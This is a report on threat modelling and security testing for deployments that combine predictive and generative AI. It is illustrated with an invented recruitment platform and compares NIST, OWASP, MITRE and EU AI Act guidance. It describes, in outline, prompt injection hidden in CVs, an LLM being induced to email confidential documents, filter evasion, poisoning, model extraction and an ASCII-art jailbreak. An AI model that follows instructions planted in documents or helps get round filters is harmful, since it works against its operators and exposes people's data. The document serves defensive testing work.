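# Security testing of deployments that combine predictive and generative AI: shared threats, specific threats and one test plan

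## Predictive and generative components in one deployment

Many organisations now run two kinds of machine-learning model in the same system. A predictive model takes an input and returns a class, a score or a forecast. Examples include spam filters and the models banks use to score card payments for fraud. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) page *COSAiS Use Cases* adds the review of job applications and credit requests. A generative model produces new content, such as text, images or calls to software tools. ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney run on generative models. The best-known type is the large language model (LLM), which composes text piece by piece based on the text in its input.

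Most predictive models learn only a decision boundary, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. In a fraud model, this boundary is a rule that separates suspicious payments from ordinary ones. An LLM learns general patterns of language from a very large body of text, and its operator steers it with written instructions. The LLM receives those instructions through the same channel as the material it works on. The taxonomy attributes many of the weaknesses of LLM applications to this lack of separation and compares it with the flaw behind SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs text from a web form as if it were a command.

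Predictive and generative components overlap because people also use generative models for predictive tasks, such as sentiment analysis, where a model labels a review as positive or negative. An LLM can do this as well as a purpose-built classifier, but it still has the weaknesses of an LLM.

It therefore helps to assign threats to individual components rather than to "the AI" as a whole. A component is one model together with its inputs, outputs, data and permissions. For a spam filter, these are the incoming mail, the verdict on each message, the labelled mail from which the model learned, and permission to move messages to the junk folder. A mixed deployment is one operational system that contains at least one predictive and one generative component. Examples are a mail service that filters spam and uses an LLM to draft replies, and a bank that scores payments for fraud and has a chatbot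 answer questions about them.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, argues for the same finer division. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* describes products in which a hosted general-purpose model and a classifier that the company runs itself handle the same request, and it recommends recording responsibilities for each component. A company that rents a hosted model is still responsible for its prompts, the data it feeds in, the permissions it grants and what it does with the output. A company that trains a model is also responsible for the training data and process. A single label for the product would hide this difference and make it unclear who can test each component.

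### A recruitment platform with three components

The worked example from here on is an invented recruitment platform. It is based on a use case that NIST (2026) outlined for its planned control overlays, which are sets of security controls tailored to one type of system. In NIST's version, an organisation uses predictive AI to scan CVs, predict which candidates will succeed and automate the first screening, and it updates the model after interviews and hires. This report adds the generative components and all the figures below.

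| Component | Model | Where the model comes from | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Logistic regression with 40 features | The company trains it in-house on past applications and retrains it each quarter on interview outcomes | Ranks candidates |
| B | LLM | A supplier hosts it | Summarises CVs, answers recruiters' questions from a store of policies and past applications, and can send email |
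| C | The same LLM as in B | The same supplier hosts it | Returns "meets" or "does not meet" for the minimum requirements |

Component A is about as simple as a predictive model gets. It works on 40 numbers per candidate, called features, such as years of relevant experience. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

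z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀x₄₀

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The features are x₁ to x₄₀, the weights are w₁ to w₄₀, and b is a constant. The result p is the model's estimate of the probability that the candidate would succeed at interview. A total of z = 0 gives p = 0.5, and z = 2 gives p of about 0.88. The platform sorts candidates by p. The whole model consists of 41 parameters (the weights and b), and each quarterly retraining recalculates them. The same features and parameters always produce the same score.

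Component B uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a recruiter asks whether a candidate has applied before, the system looks up matching policies and past applications, adds them to the question and sends everything to the LLM. The material it looks up is called retrieval data. The LLM did not learn these documents in training and can use them only during that request, so anyone who can change the document store can change the answers without changing the model. Because B can send email, a bad output may also reach people other than the recruiter.

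Component C runs on the same LLM as B, but it counts as a separate component because its output and permissions differ. It returns one of two labels, as an ordinary classifier would, but it uses the kind of model that runs a chatbot. This combination makes C an awkward case for several kinds of test.

Components A, B and C share the CV upload, the parser and the application database. When a candidate uploads a file, the parser, which is conventional software, extracts the text and relevant fields and writes them to the database. Each component then reads the data it needs from the database.

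### What AI security testing adds

To check whether this platform is secure, a company can start with two familiar kinds of test. OWASP's *AI security testing* keeps both and adds a third.

Conventional security testing, or penetration testing, looks for flaws in the software and its configuration. On the recruitment platform, a penetration tester would check whether a malformed PDF can crash or take over the parser, whether an ordinary user can open restricted records, and whether the database can be reached from the internet. This testing matters as much in an AI system as in any other software. OWASP counts document parsers and search interfaces as ordinary attack surface, whatever model is used with them.

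Model performance validation compares a model's outputs with the expected ones on a test set that represents normal use. The company could set aside past applications with known interview outcomes and check, after each retraining, that component A still ranks them about as well as before. This is usually quality control. Its one use in security is to detect whether someone has permanently altered the model's behaviour by tampering with the training data or the model itself. A fall in accuracy does not prove tampering, because the job market may have changed since the company collected its data.

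AI security testing simulates attacks on the model, and OWASP treats it as part of AI red teaming, the broader practice of trying to make an AI system fail. It can find weaknesses that penetration testing and model validation miss. For example, a candidate might submit a valid CV through the normal upload page, worded to push up the score from component A. The penetration tester has nothing to report, since all the software worked as its developers intended. The validation set contains no such CV, because it represents honest applicants. A tester can find the weakness only by acting as a dishonest candidate and searching for wording that raises the score.

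Cryptographers can often prove security under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use, and that most defences rest on evidence that they seem to work in practice. Testing therefore matters more here than in some other branches of security, and its results also go out of date sooner. OWASP advises recording the data, threat model, model version, configuration and operating context with every result, because a change to a model, a prompt or a retrieval source can invalidate earlier evidence. Component A changes every quarter by design, and the LLM behind B and C may change whenever the supplier updates it, possibly with little notice, so a clean result from the spring may be weak evidence about the system running in the autumn.

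An LLM can give different outputs for the same input, so a single failed attack on B or C is weak evidence of safety, and OWASP tells testers to run such attacks several times. Component A needs only one run per input until it is retrained.

### Threats, attack surfaces and threat models

A threat is something an attacker could do to cause harm through the system, such as stealing a model or biasing its decisions. The attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can reach the system. OWASP groups threats to AI by whether they occur during development, through normal use of the model, or elsewhere in the running system.

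An attacker can often cause the same harm in more than one way. To find out whether a certain person once applied for a job, an attacker could break into the company's development environment and read the training data. The attacker could also try membership inference, which means entering that person's details into component A and checking the output for signs that the model was trained on that record. Locking the database prevents the break-in but not membership inference.

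A threat model describes which threats apply to a particular system in theory, how they could happen in practice, and what their impact would be. To prepare one, OWASP suggests drawing a diagram of how data, instructions and actions flow through the system, listing the models, data, prompts and tools at each step, and giving each item an owner. For the recruitment platform, the diagram would show that a single file from a stranger ends up in three places.

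### What the attacker can see and change

How an attack could happen depends heavily on the attacker's access. An attacker may know the model's parameters, may only be able to query it, or may only be able to influence data that it will use. Real attackers can also combine several kinds of access. Vassilev and colleagues rightly separate knowledge from control in their taxonomy, because someone may be able to copy a model's parameters without being able to alter them.

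An attacker with full knowledge has the model's parameters and can usually calculate which change to an input will move the output most. In the taxonomy, this is a white-box attack, and OWASP's term is "perfect knowledge". For component A, the attacker would need all 41 parameters, perhaps from a stolen file or a careless employee. The attacker can prepare everything offline, so the platform's logs would contain no sign of the attack until the finished CV arrived.

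An attacker with query access sends inputs and observes outputs but cannot see inside the system. This is the black-box case, or zero knowledge in OWASP's wording. The attacker learns more when the outputs are more detailed. A score to several decimal places reveals more than "meets" or "does not meet", and some LLM services return the probabilities of individual words along with the text. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical kind because they need only the interface that ordinary users have.

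Many cases fall in between, and the taxonomy calls these gray-box. A former employee might remember which 40 features component A uses but none of the weights. An outsider with a collection of similar applications could train a substitute model, known as a surrogate, test attacks on it, and try the successful inputs on the real platform. Keeping the parameters secret makes attacks harder but does not prevent them.

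An attacker who can influence only the data may never see an output. They might plant records that the model will be trained on, or alter a document that the system will later retrieve when someone else asks a question. This kind of access is easy to underrate because the attacker is not logged in or using the model in the ordinary sense.

The two guides differ somewhat on how much access a tester should assume. OWASP allows testers to skip the perfect-knowledge attack when a real attacker is very unlikely to obtain the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues accept that full knowledge is a very strong assumption, but value it for measuring a system against the worst case. The perfect-knowledge attack is easy to run on component A because the company already holds all 41 parameters, so there seems little reason to leave it out. Only the supplier has the LLM's parameters, so the company has to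 test B and C through queries and data.

A job candidate has no recruiter login, knows none of the model parameters, and controls only one file, the CV. But three components process that file. A scores it, C labels it, and B summarises it and may retrieve it long afterwards when a recruiter asks about past applicants. If an interview follows, the application and its outcome also become part of the data on which the company next retrains A. The security team therefore needs to decide which attacks to test on each component.

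## Published threat lists and what "shared" means in them

A security team can start with the lists of threats to AI systems published by NIST, OWASP and other bodies, and copy the entries that fit its components. Some of these lists have one part for predictive AI and another for generative AI, with certain threats in both. One test is sometimes enough for a threat that appears in both parts, but sometimes the two entries have little in common except their name and need separate tests.

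### Four senses of "shared"

Two components can share a threat in at least four senses.

| Sense | What the components have in common | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Same name | A published list uses one label for both | Look up the label |
| Same mechanism | The attacker changes the same kind of thing, and the change affects both models in the same way | Write out the attack step by step for each component |
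| Same test | The same steps, test inputs and measure of success work on both | Try to run one component's test on the other without rewriting it |
| Same control | One safeguard lowers the risk to both | Ask whether removing it would expose both |

Data poisoning means changing a model's training data so that the model later behaves differently. It shows that a threat can be shared in some of these senses but not others. Vassilev and colleagues list it under one label for both predictive and generative models. The mechanism is also broadly the same, since the attacker adds or alters training examples in either case. The taxonomy describes the controls for generative models as largely the same as those for predictive ones. For example, keeping records of where training data came from helps whoever trains either kind of model.

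The test for data poisoning differs between the components. For component A, the company can copy its training data, add some invented applications with false interview outcomes, retrain the model and compare the rankings before and after. Retraining a model with 41 parameters takes very little time, so the company can repeat the test with ten invented applications, then a hundred, to see how many an attacker would need. It cannot do this with the LLM behind B and C, because the supplier controls the training data and retraining an LLM would be slow and expensive. The company can only ask the supplier for evidence and look for odd behaviour from outside. A test report that said only that data poisoning had been tested would therefore be misleading about B and C, although true of A.

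Membership inference has a similar problem. The company knows which past applications it used to train A, so it can check a tester's guesses. It usually has no such list for a supplier's LLM, and without one a tester cannot check whether a guess is correct.

Two threats with different names can also share a test. OWASP publishes a procedure for testing prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a generative model instructions that work against its operator's intent. In one step, the tester rewrites each attack with synonyms, encodings or different formatting to get it past any filters. OWASP notes that this is essentially an evasion test on the filters. A filter that sorts inputs into "harmful" and "harmless" performs a predictive task, even when it protects a chatbot. Someone with experience of getting spam past a spam filter could therefore help test component B, although evasion and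 prompt injection usually appear in separate lists.

Controls can also be shared. Vassilev and colleagues mention limits on the number of queries both as a defence against copying a predictive model and as a way of making direct attacks on a generative model harder. One limit on the platform's interface could serve both purposes, although the taxonomy warns that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around defences of this kind.

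In other cases, two controls share only a general idea. Randomised smoothing protects a classifier by adding random noise to an input and returning the class that the model predicts most often. A defence called SmoothLLM applies the same idea to an LLM by sending several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combining the outputs. According to the taxonomy, this requires several LLM queries for each prompt and may reduce the quality of the answers. The company could not use evidence that smoothing works on an image classifier to decide whether SmoothLLM justifies the extra queries and possible loss of quality in component B.

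Even threats to the same model under the same heading may need different controls. The taxonomy classes both membership inference and model extraction (copying a model's parameters or behaviour by querying it) as privacy compromises. Differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much a model can reveal about any one training record, protects against membership inference. It does not guarantee protection against model extraction, because it protects the training data rather than the model.

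### OWASP's lists by model type

OWASP gives testers short lists of key threats for predictive, generative and agentic AI. An agentic system uses a model to carry out a task in several steps, usually with software tools such as a web browser or an email account.

| Predictive AI | Generative AI | Agentic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Prompt injection | Goal hijacking |
| Model exfiltration | Sensitive data output | Unauthorised use of tools |
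| Model poisoning | Insecure output handling | Spread of an attack between agents |
| | | Poisoning of persistent memory |
| | | Agent escape |
| | | Abuse of delegation chains |

Evasion means crafting input data that contains no instructions but causes a model to make a wrong decision. OWASP calls model extraction "model exfiltration". Insecure output handling is a weakness in the software around the model, where that software passes on the model's output without checking whether it contains, for example, a database command.

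The predictive and generative lists have no entry in common. The generative list omits model theft and poisoning, but OWASP does not claim that LLMs are safe from them. It strongly encourages testers to consult the full set of threats in its AI Exchange, which includes the short lists.

The entries also vary in how much they cover. OWASP describes sensitive data output as a form of prompt injection, so two of the three generative entries overlap. Its model poisoning entry includes tampering with the training data, the data pipeline, the model itself or the training supply chain. In the NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues treat data poisoning and model poisoning as separate attacks. Testers who follow OWASP may therefore mean something different by "model poisoning" than testers who follow NIST, so the team should agree on definitions before it compares results.

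Component C shows the danger of using only one of the short lists. Since C is an LLM, the team might choose the generative list. That list includes prompt injection, which clearly applies because a candidate could hide an instruction in a CV. It also includes sensitive data output, which hardly applies as long as the platform accepts only "meets" or "does not meet" from C. But it omits evasion, which appears only in the predictive list. A candidate could fill a CV with phrases that resemble the minimum requirements, and this might be enough to change the label without giving C any instruction.

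Component B can send email, so the team should add at least unauthorised tool use from the agentic list, even though the company might think of B as a chatbot. The other agentic entries matter less here because B does not work with other agents.

OWASP volunteers have also written two top-ten lists. The 2023 edition of the *OWASP Machine Learning Security Top Ten* begins with input manipulation, also called evasion. It also includes data poisoning, membership inference, model theft and supply-chain attacks. The 2025 edition of the *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* begins with prompt injection. It also lists sensitive information disclosure, data and model poisoning, supply-chain weaknesses, and excessive agency, which means giving a model more permissions or freedom to act than its task requires.

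Poisoning and supply-chain attacks are easy to find in both top tens. Model theft has its own entry in the machine-learning list, but in the 2025 LLM list it falls under "unbounded consumption", an entry mostly about excessive use of a model and the resulting costs. A team that compared only the headings would wrongly conclude that model theft affects only predictive models.

### The index in NIST's taxonomy

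The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues contains a longer list. Its index has separate parts for predictive and generative AI and gives each attack a number, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion, so that other documents can refer to it exactly. Cisco, whose researchers helped to write the taxonomy, describes the index as one of the main additions to the 2025 edition. It adds that the previous edition concentrated on predictive AI and had only a preliminary section on generative AI.

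The index lists 15 attacks for predictive AI and 13 for generative AI, counting each number once within each part. Five numbers appear in both parts, so the index contains 23 different attacks.

| Predictive part only (10) | Both parts (5) | Generative part only (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoning that harms availability (011) | Data poisoning (013) | Indirect prompt injection (015) |
| Clean-label poisoning (012) | Backdoor poisoning (023) | Prompt injection (018) |
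| Energy-latency attacks (014) | Targeted poisoning (024) | Misaligned outputs (027) |
| Clean-label backdoor (021) | Membership inference (033) | Prompt extraction (035) |
| Evasion (022) | Model poisoning in the supply chain (051) | Leaking information from user interactions (036) |
| Black-box evasion (025) | | Training data attacks (037) |
| Model poisoning that harms integrity (026) | | Data extraction (038) |
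| Model extraction (031) | | Compromising connected resources (039) |
| Reconstruction (032) | | |
| Property inference (034) | | |

Four of the five attacks in the middle column are forms of poisoning. Backdoor poisoning makes a model misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger, and targeted poisoning changes its behaviour on a few chosen inputs. The only other attack that appears in both parts is membership inference.

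The table may need a small correction. In June 2025, NIST noted on its web page for the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues that page x had an error, which a later revision would fix. That page contains the predictive part of the index and the beginning of the generative part.

The fraction "5 out of 23" also doesn't measure how much testing a team can reuse, because the numbered attacks differ greatly in breadth. Splitting or merging a few entries would change the fraction, even if the attacks stayed the same. Model poisoning has three numbers, one each for attacks on availability, attacks on integrity and attacks through the supply chain. Black-box evasion has its own number, although it is a kind of evasion. Prompt injection has a single number that appears under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse.

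More importantly, the main text of the taxonomy describes much overlap that the index omits. Model extraction has a number only in the predictive part, yet the chapter on generative AI first lists it among the attacks that apply to both kinds of model, and later describes researchers who extracted some internal details of commercial LLMs. Property inference, which means learning something about the training data as a whole, such as the proportion of women in it, also appears only in the predictive part, but the main text cites a demonstration on generative adversarial networks, a type of generative model.

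Evasion is a less obvious example of a shared threat. The predictive chapter illustrates the difficulties of evasion in text with an attack on chatbots. The attackers drew a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters, and the chatbot gave them information that it would have refused if they had typed the word normally. According to the generative chapter, some automated methods of finding harmful prompts come from earlier attacks on language classifiers. Evasion techniques therefore apply to both kinds of AI, even though the index lists evasion under predictive AI and prompt injection under generative AI.

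The predictive chapter mixes predictive and generative AI even in its account of real incidents. Its first example of a poisoning attack outside the laboratory is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which appears alongside Google's spam filter.

The main text also includes attacks whose numbers are missing from the index. Attack 016 uses indirect prompt injection to make a generative system unavailable, and 017 does this by instructing the model to carry out a time-consuming task before it answers. The harm resembles that of an energy-latency attack, in which an attacker uses queries to slow a model down or make it consume more energy. The index lists energy-latency attacks only under predictive AI.

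That label is unhelpful for the recruitment platform. Component A multiplies 40 features by 40 weights for every candidate, so no wording in a CV can make it noticeably slower. Component B might follow an instruction in a CV to write an extremely long summary. Only Component B, the generative one, is exposed to this kind of harm, which the index lists under predictive AI.

#### Goals and capabilities

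The taxonomy also classifies attacks by what the attacker wants and can control. Components are often easier to compare by these categories than by attack name.

An attacker of either kind of model may want to stop others from using the system (availability), make it produce wrong results (integrity) or obtain restricted information from it (privacy). With generative AI, an attacker may have a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around restrictions to obtain harmful output. A recruiter who persuaded B to write threatening emails would be misusing it. Misuse has no real equivalent for A, which can only produce a number.

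The taxonomy lists six capabilities for attackers of predictive AI and four for attackers of generative AI. Three appear in both lists: changing the training data, changing the model and sending queries. The others can be more alike than their names suggest. For example, "testing data control" means that an attacker can change the inputs a predictive model will process, while "resource control" means that an attacker can change documents or web pages a generative model will process.

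A candidate who uploads a CV to the recruitment platform has both. The CV is test data for component A and a resource for component B. A team that wrote separate threat models for A and B would give this one action two names and might not notice that one file could attack both.

The names and numbers may also change. NIST (2025) announced plans to update the taxonomy every year, although slides by Vassilev list only the 2023 and 2025 editions before an undated future one. A team that uses the numbers in its test records should note which edition they come from.

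### Lists with other structures

Some threat lists do not separate predictive from generative AI. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs one of them, ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), a knowledge base of attack techniques and case studies. ATLAS groups techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage of an attack, from gathering information to causing harm.

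This structure suits attacks that involve several techniques. In one ATLAS case that Vassilev and colleagues mention, researchers trained a model to imitate the email protection system of the security company Proofpoint, then used what they had learned from it to get past the real system. OWASP's short list for predictive AI would divide this attack into model exfiltration and evasion. ATLAS keeps the steps together, so a tester can see that preventing the exfiltration might have prevented the evasion.

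OWASP also has such a list, the *AI Testing Guide*, led by Matteo Meucci and Marco Morana. It is an incubator project, OWASP's category for early-stage projects. The guide groups tests into four layers: application, model, infrastructure and data. Prompt injection is in the application layer and evasion is in the model layer.

Layers help identify who can carry out a test. The recruitment company can test all four layers of component A. For B and C, it can test its own application, its document store and the infrastructure it runs, but it has no access to the LLM's internals. A list by model type would not show this difference.

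OWASP also uses layers in its advice on retrieval-augmented generation, the method by which component B looks up documents before it answers. The layers cover how the system takes in documents, indexes them, retrieves them and adds them to the prompt, and what happens to the output. Several of the tests OWASP recommends hardly involve the LLM. In one, testers query the search index directly with different users' credentials and check which documents come back. If the index returns a restricted document to the wrong user, the system fails the test, even if the LLM does not use the document in its answer.

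If the search software on the recruitment platform did not enforce the access rules, a recruiter could see a past application that should have been off limits. This failure would be in the software that connects the predictive and generative systems, not in either system, so a team with only a separate threat list for each might leave out the test for it.

EN 304 223, the baseline AI security standard from the European standards body ETSI, has 13 principles that follow the life of a system from secure design to end of life. A standard like this helps a company see when to act, but a tester would still need a list of attacks to know what to try.

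*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft for NIST, uses yet another division. Its three focus areas are securing the components of AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. The recruitment platform belongs in the first. The third would be relevant if, for instance, criminals used an LLM to write thousands of convincing fake applications, whether or not they attacked any of the platform's models.

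### What official texts ask of a mixed deployment

NIST's planned control overlays deal with mixed deployments most directly. In its January 2026 outline, NIST stated that organisations with several types of AI can use the overlays "collectively". Each overlay will have its own controls, so NIST expects a company to combine overlays. It has not proposed a single overlay for mixed systems.

The recruitment company might need several of them. NIST plans an overview, IR 8605, followed by four volumes:

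- IR 8605A, on using and fine-tuning predictive AI, would apply to component A.
- IR 8605B, on adapting and using generative AI, would apply to B and C.
- IR 8605C, on controls for AI developers, might also apply, because the company trains A itself.
- IR 8605D, on agents, might apply to B, depending on how much freedom B has to send email.

The same control could appear in more than one volume. One example is least privilege, the rule that users and software should have only the access they need. NIST's example for predictive AI limits the access rights of users, services, models and data pipelines. For component B, the company would also have to decide whom the LLM may email. A tester would therefore check different permissions in the two cases, even though the control has the same name.

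NIST proposes matching the attacks in the taxonomy to controls in its general security catalogue, SP 800-53, identifying the controls that an organisation should already have, and tailoring the controls to each use case. Each entry would include the number of the relevant attack. This would make it easy to trace a control back to a threat, but any gap in the index could carry over to the controls. If NIST relied on the index alone, the overlay for generative AI would contain nothing for model extraction, because the index lists that attack only under predictive AI, even though a company that had fine-tuned its own LLM would still want to protect it from copying.

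The overlays are late. NIST first hoped to publish a draft for comment early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it moved the target for IR 8605 and IR 8605A to the third quarter, which ended in June. The project page, last updated on 20 October 2026, still has the January outline but no draft of either document.

In October 2026 NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS), which may confuse people who search for it. An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The overlays still cover the same kinds of system, including models as simple as component A, and NIST has not changed its earlier documents.

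The European Union's AI Act applies its main list of attacks according to a system's use, not its type. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The Act's high-risk uses include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Components A and C both do this kind of work, so the same list applies to both, even though A is a logistic regression and C is an LLM.

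Article 15(5) describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake. A CV with hidden instructions seems to fit that description, although the Article does not name prompt injection. A company would be taking a risk if it left prompt injection out of its tests just because the Act uses older vocabulary.

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a category for the most capable models, to carry out and document adversarial testing. If the LLM behind B and C is in this category, its supplier has this duty. The supplier's tests will not cover the recruitment company's prompts, document store or email permissions, so they cannot replace the company's own tests.

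The two duties also start at different times. Article 55 has applied since August 2025. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

### One list or several

The best argument for separate lists is that people will use them. Cisco cites a World Economic Forum survey in which 66% of organisations expected AI to have the most significant impact on cybersecurity in the coming year, but only 37% had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment. An organisation with no such process is more likely to finish a list of three threats than a list of 23. A short list is also easier to teach to someone new to AI testing.

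Separate lists also match the way testers work. OWASP divides its review of testing tools into tools for predictive AI and tools for generative AI. To find the smallest change that raises a score from component A, a tester needs some mathematics and a tool that can search for it. Testing component B takes more experience with language, web applications and access rights. A company may well hire different people for these jobs, and each will want a list that covers their own work.

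The argument for a single list is that two separate lists can both omit the same threat. For example, Cisco explains that the taxonomy's diagrams of predictive and generative attacks leave out supply-chain attacks because these attacks are not specific to a model. Someone who worked only from the two diagrams would miss a category that matters to both kinds of AI. Component C raises the same problem within a single model, since its threats come partly from each list.

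A single list takes more work. With 23 numbered attacks and three components, the recruitment company would have to make 69 decisions, compared with nine if it checked each component only against the short list for its model type. But most of the extra decisions would be quick. For example, prompt injection cannot affect component A directly because A receives 40 numbers and cannot follow instructions.

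For a mixed deployment, the single list seems worth the extra effort, at least as a record of what the team has considered. The short lists can still help the team decide where to begin and whom to ask. OWASP tells testers of agentic and retrieval systems to report what they did not test, which would be useful here too. The company should keep "prompt injection, component A" on the list with a note that A was not tested for it because A reads only numbers. If the company later replaces A with an LLM that ranks candidates from the full text of their CVs, someone can see from the note that this reason no longer holds.

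## Deciding which threats apply to a component

The recruitment company has three components and 23 numbered attacks to consider, so it needs a consistent way to make 69 decisions. OWASP describes one in its AI Exchange. The company answers a series of questions about how it builds and uses its AI, and each answer adds certain threats to the list. The company then drops any threat that would do little harm, or that nobody has both the motive and the access to carry out.

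### OWASP's decision questions

OWASP wrote the questions for a whole system, but the company can answer them for one component at a time. The table lists the questions in OWASP's order. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data.

| Question | Answer | Threats to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model generative? | Yes | Direct prompt injection, if an attacker can give the model input and its output could do harm; indirect prompt injection, if the system puts untrusted data into the prompt |
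| Who trains or fine-tunes the model? | A supplier | Model poisoning in the supply chain |
| | The company | Data poisoning; direct changes to the model during development |
| Does the system add data to the model's input? | Yes | Manipulation of that data; theft of that data, if the system keeps it in a database |
| Who runs the model? | A supplier | Changes to the model in operation, which the supplier has to prevent |
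| | The company | Changes to the model in operation, which the company has to prevent |
| Does the model classify? | Yes | Evasion |
| Can the model trigger actions? | Yes | The same threats as above, usually with worse consequences |
| Does the company train the model on sensitive data? | Yes | Disclosure in the output; reconstruction of training records; membership inference; theft from the development environment |
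| Does the company train the model, and is it either valuable or open to evasion? | Yes | Model extraction; theft of the model file |
| Is the input data sensitive? | Yes | Leaks of the input |
| Does the model produce text? | Yes | Output that attacks other software, such as a malicious script on a web page |

OWASP also tells every organisation to guard against resource exhaustion, in which heavy use makes a model slow, unavailable or expensive.

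The question about data added to the input covers retrieval data, an agent's memory and the system prompt (the standing instructions that a company sends to an LLM with every request). Component C looks up no documents, but the company still has to protect the instructions that tell C the minimum requirements. Anyone who could edit those instructions could change the result for every candidate.

The threat of sensitive data disclosure also applies to retrieval data. OWASP advises companies to treat this data like training data, because the model can repeat it in its output. The recruitment company did not train the LLM behind B, but B can still reveal a past application that it has just looked up.

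Some threats apply only under certain conditions. Membership inference matters only if a person's presence in the training data is itself sensitive. OWASP gives the example of a model that predicts criminal careers and is trained only on data about convicted or alleged criminals. A job application reveals much less, but a candidate may not want their current employer to find out about it.

The question about actions helps the company judge how much harm the other threats could do. OWASP's examples of actions range from adding an entry to a database to closing a watertight door on a ship. The harm can also be greater if a manipulated model can read sensitive data and send it to an outsider, as B might do by email.

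### Harm, motive and access

The questions produce a list of threats that apply in theory, but many of them may not matter in practice. For example, a company does not need to prevent attackers from reconstructing its training data if that data is not sensitive. OWASP's guide reports many cases of organisations protecting themselves against threats that did not really matter to them.

The same is true of some attacks on generative models. An LLM that reads untrusted documents is in theory open to indirect prompt injection. If a company worries only about leaks of confidential data, and the system cannot send data to an attacker, OWASP considers the threat theoretical and sees no need to treat the risk. The recruitment company cannot dismiss the threat to B on these grounds, because B can send email.

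OWASP uses two examples to show why motive and access matter. A spammer wants messages to get past a spam filter and controls every word in them, so they can add words to avoid detection. A patient who sends in a photograph of their skin for diagnosis usually has no reason to want a wrong answer, and has little control over the picture other than by painting their skin. Both models classify their inputs, so evasion applies to both in theory, but only the spam filter has an obvious attacker.

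OWASP then complicates the skin example by supposing that a patient fakes a skin disease to claim compensation from a restaurant. The model and the photograph are the same as before, but someone now has a motive to fool the model. A security team made up only of engineers could easily overlook this motive, so it should also ask people who know the business how someone might profit from a wrong result.

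Even an attacker with a motive may have an easier way to reach their goal than attacking the model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) discusses researchers who altered medical images to change a model's cancer diagnosis. To do this in a real hospital, an attacker would need to get into its systems and change images without anyone noticing. Raff and colleagues point out that someone with that much access could alter the patient's medical record instead.

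The researchers also rate nine combinations of attack and access for an average company. They consider evasion realistic and poisoning unrealistic when the attacker has limited knowledge of the model. They rate attacks with full knowledge as impractical, since anyone who knows that much probably has easier ways to do damage. These ratings are their own judgement, and they accept that a particular company may differ from the average.

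The recruitment company's component A learns from strangers' applications, so an outsider can add to its training data without breaking into anything. The company should therefore keep poisoning on its list of threats for A, even if most companies could reasonably give that threat little attention.

It is easier to decide whether evasion applies to A. A candidate has a motive, because they want the job, and access, because they write the CV. A successful attack may harm the company by leading it to interview a weaker candidate and overlook a better one. The company should therefore test A for evasion.

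### Why the type of model is only a starting point

There is a simple argument for asking all these questions instead of using one list for predictive models and another for generative ones. It has two premises:

1. An attack exploits particular properties of a component, such as what it reads, what it learned from or what it has permission to do.
2. The type of model is an imperfect guide to those properties.

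If both are true, the type of model can suggest which threats to consider first, but it cannot show that the list is complete.

Removing a property illustrates the first premise. An attacker could use prompt injection to make B email a confidential document, but not if the company withdrew B's permission to send email. B would still be a generative model, and a candidate could still manipulate its summaries.

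OWASP's advice on rule-based systems also supports the first premise. These systems follow rules that people wrote, and many use no machine learning. An attacker can still evade one by finding a loophole in its rules, or copy it by training a model on its inputs and outputs. OWASP lists these attacks under predictive AI, but they can work on any system that turns inputs into decisions.

The second premise needs more qualification, because a company can infer a good deal from the type of model. LLMs can respond to written instructions, but a logistic regression with 40 numerical features cannot. Companies also tend to get their generative models from suppliers, since training one can cost millions of dollars. But a company has to look at the component itself to find out whether the input is confidential, who runs the model and whether it can trigger actions.

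OWASP similarly states that the threats to generative and predictive AI largely overlap and that only a few are specific to generative AI, though the level of risk can differ greatly. For example, it rates membership inference as a low or even non-existent risk for generative models, although NIST's index lists this attack for both types. A team can therefore use the model type to help estimate a risk, even when the type does not determine whether the threat applies.

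A team that relies on a component's type to decide which threats to test could miss some that apply. OWASP's short list of generative AI threats for testers would leave out evasion of component C, even though the decision question about classification explicitly includes generative models.

Under the decision question, whether model extraction applies also depends on who trained the model and whether it is valuable or open to evasion, not on whether it is predictive or generative. A company that had fine-tuned its own LLM at great expense would have to consider extraction, while a company that rented an ordinary classifier could leave it to the supplier to protect the classifier's commercial value.

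The question about extraction also has a gap, because it covers only models that the company trains. If the supplier of the LLM behind C sells access to the public, a candidate doesn't need to steal the model to prepare an attack, but can rent it, guess at the company's instructions and try different versions of a CV without the company noticing. The company should take this into account when it tests C for evasion, even if protecting the LLM from theft is the supplier's job.

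#### Do the questions need too much expertise?

One objection to the questions is that answering them takes more expertise than using a checklist. Someone who knows little about machine learning can work through a list of three threats, but might wrongly answer "no" to a question and rule out a threat before anyone has tested for it.

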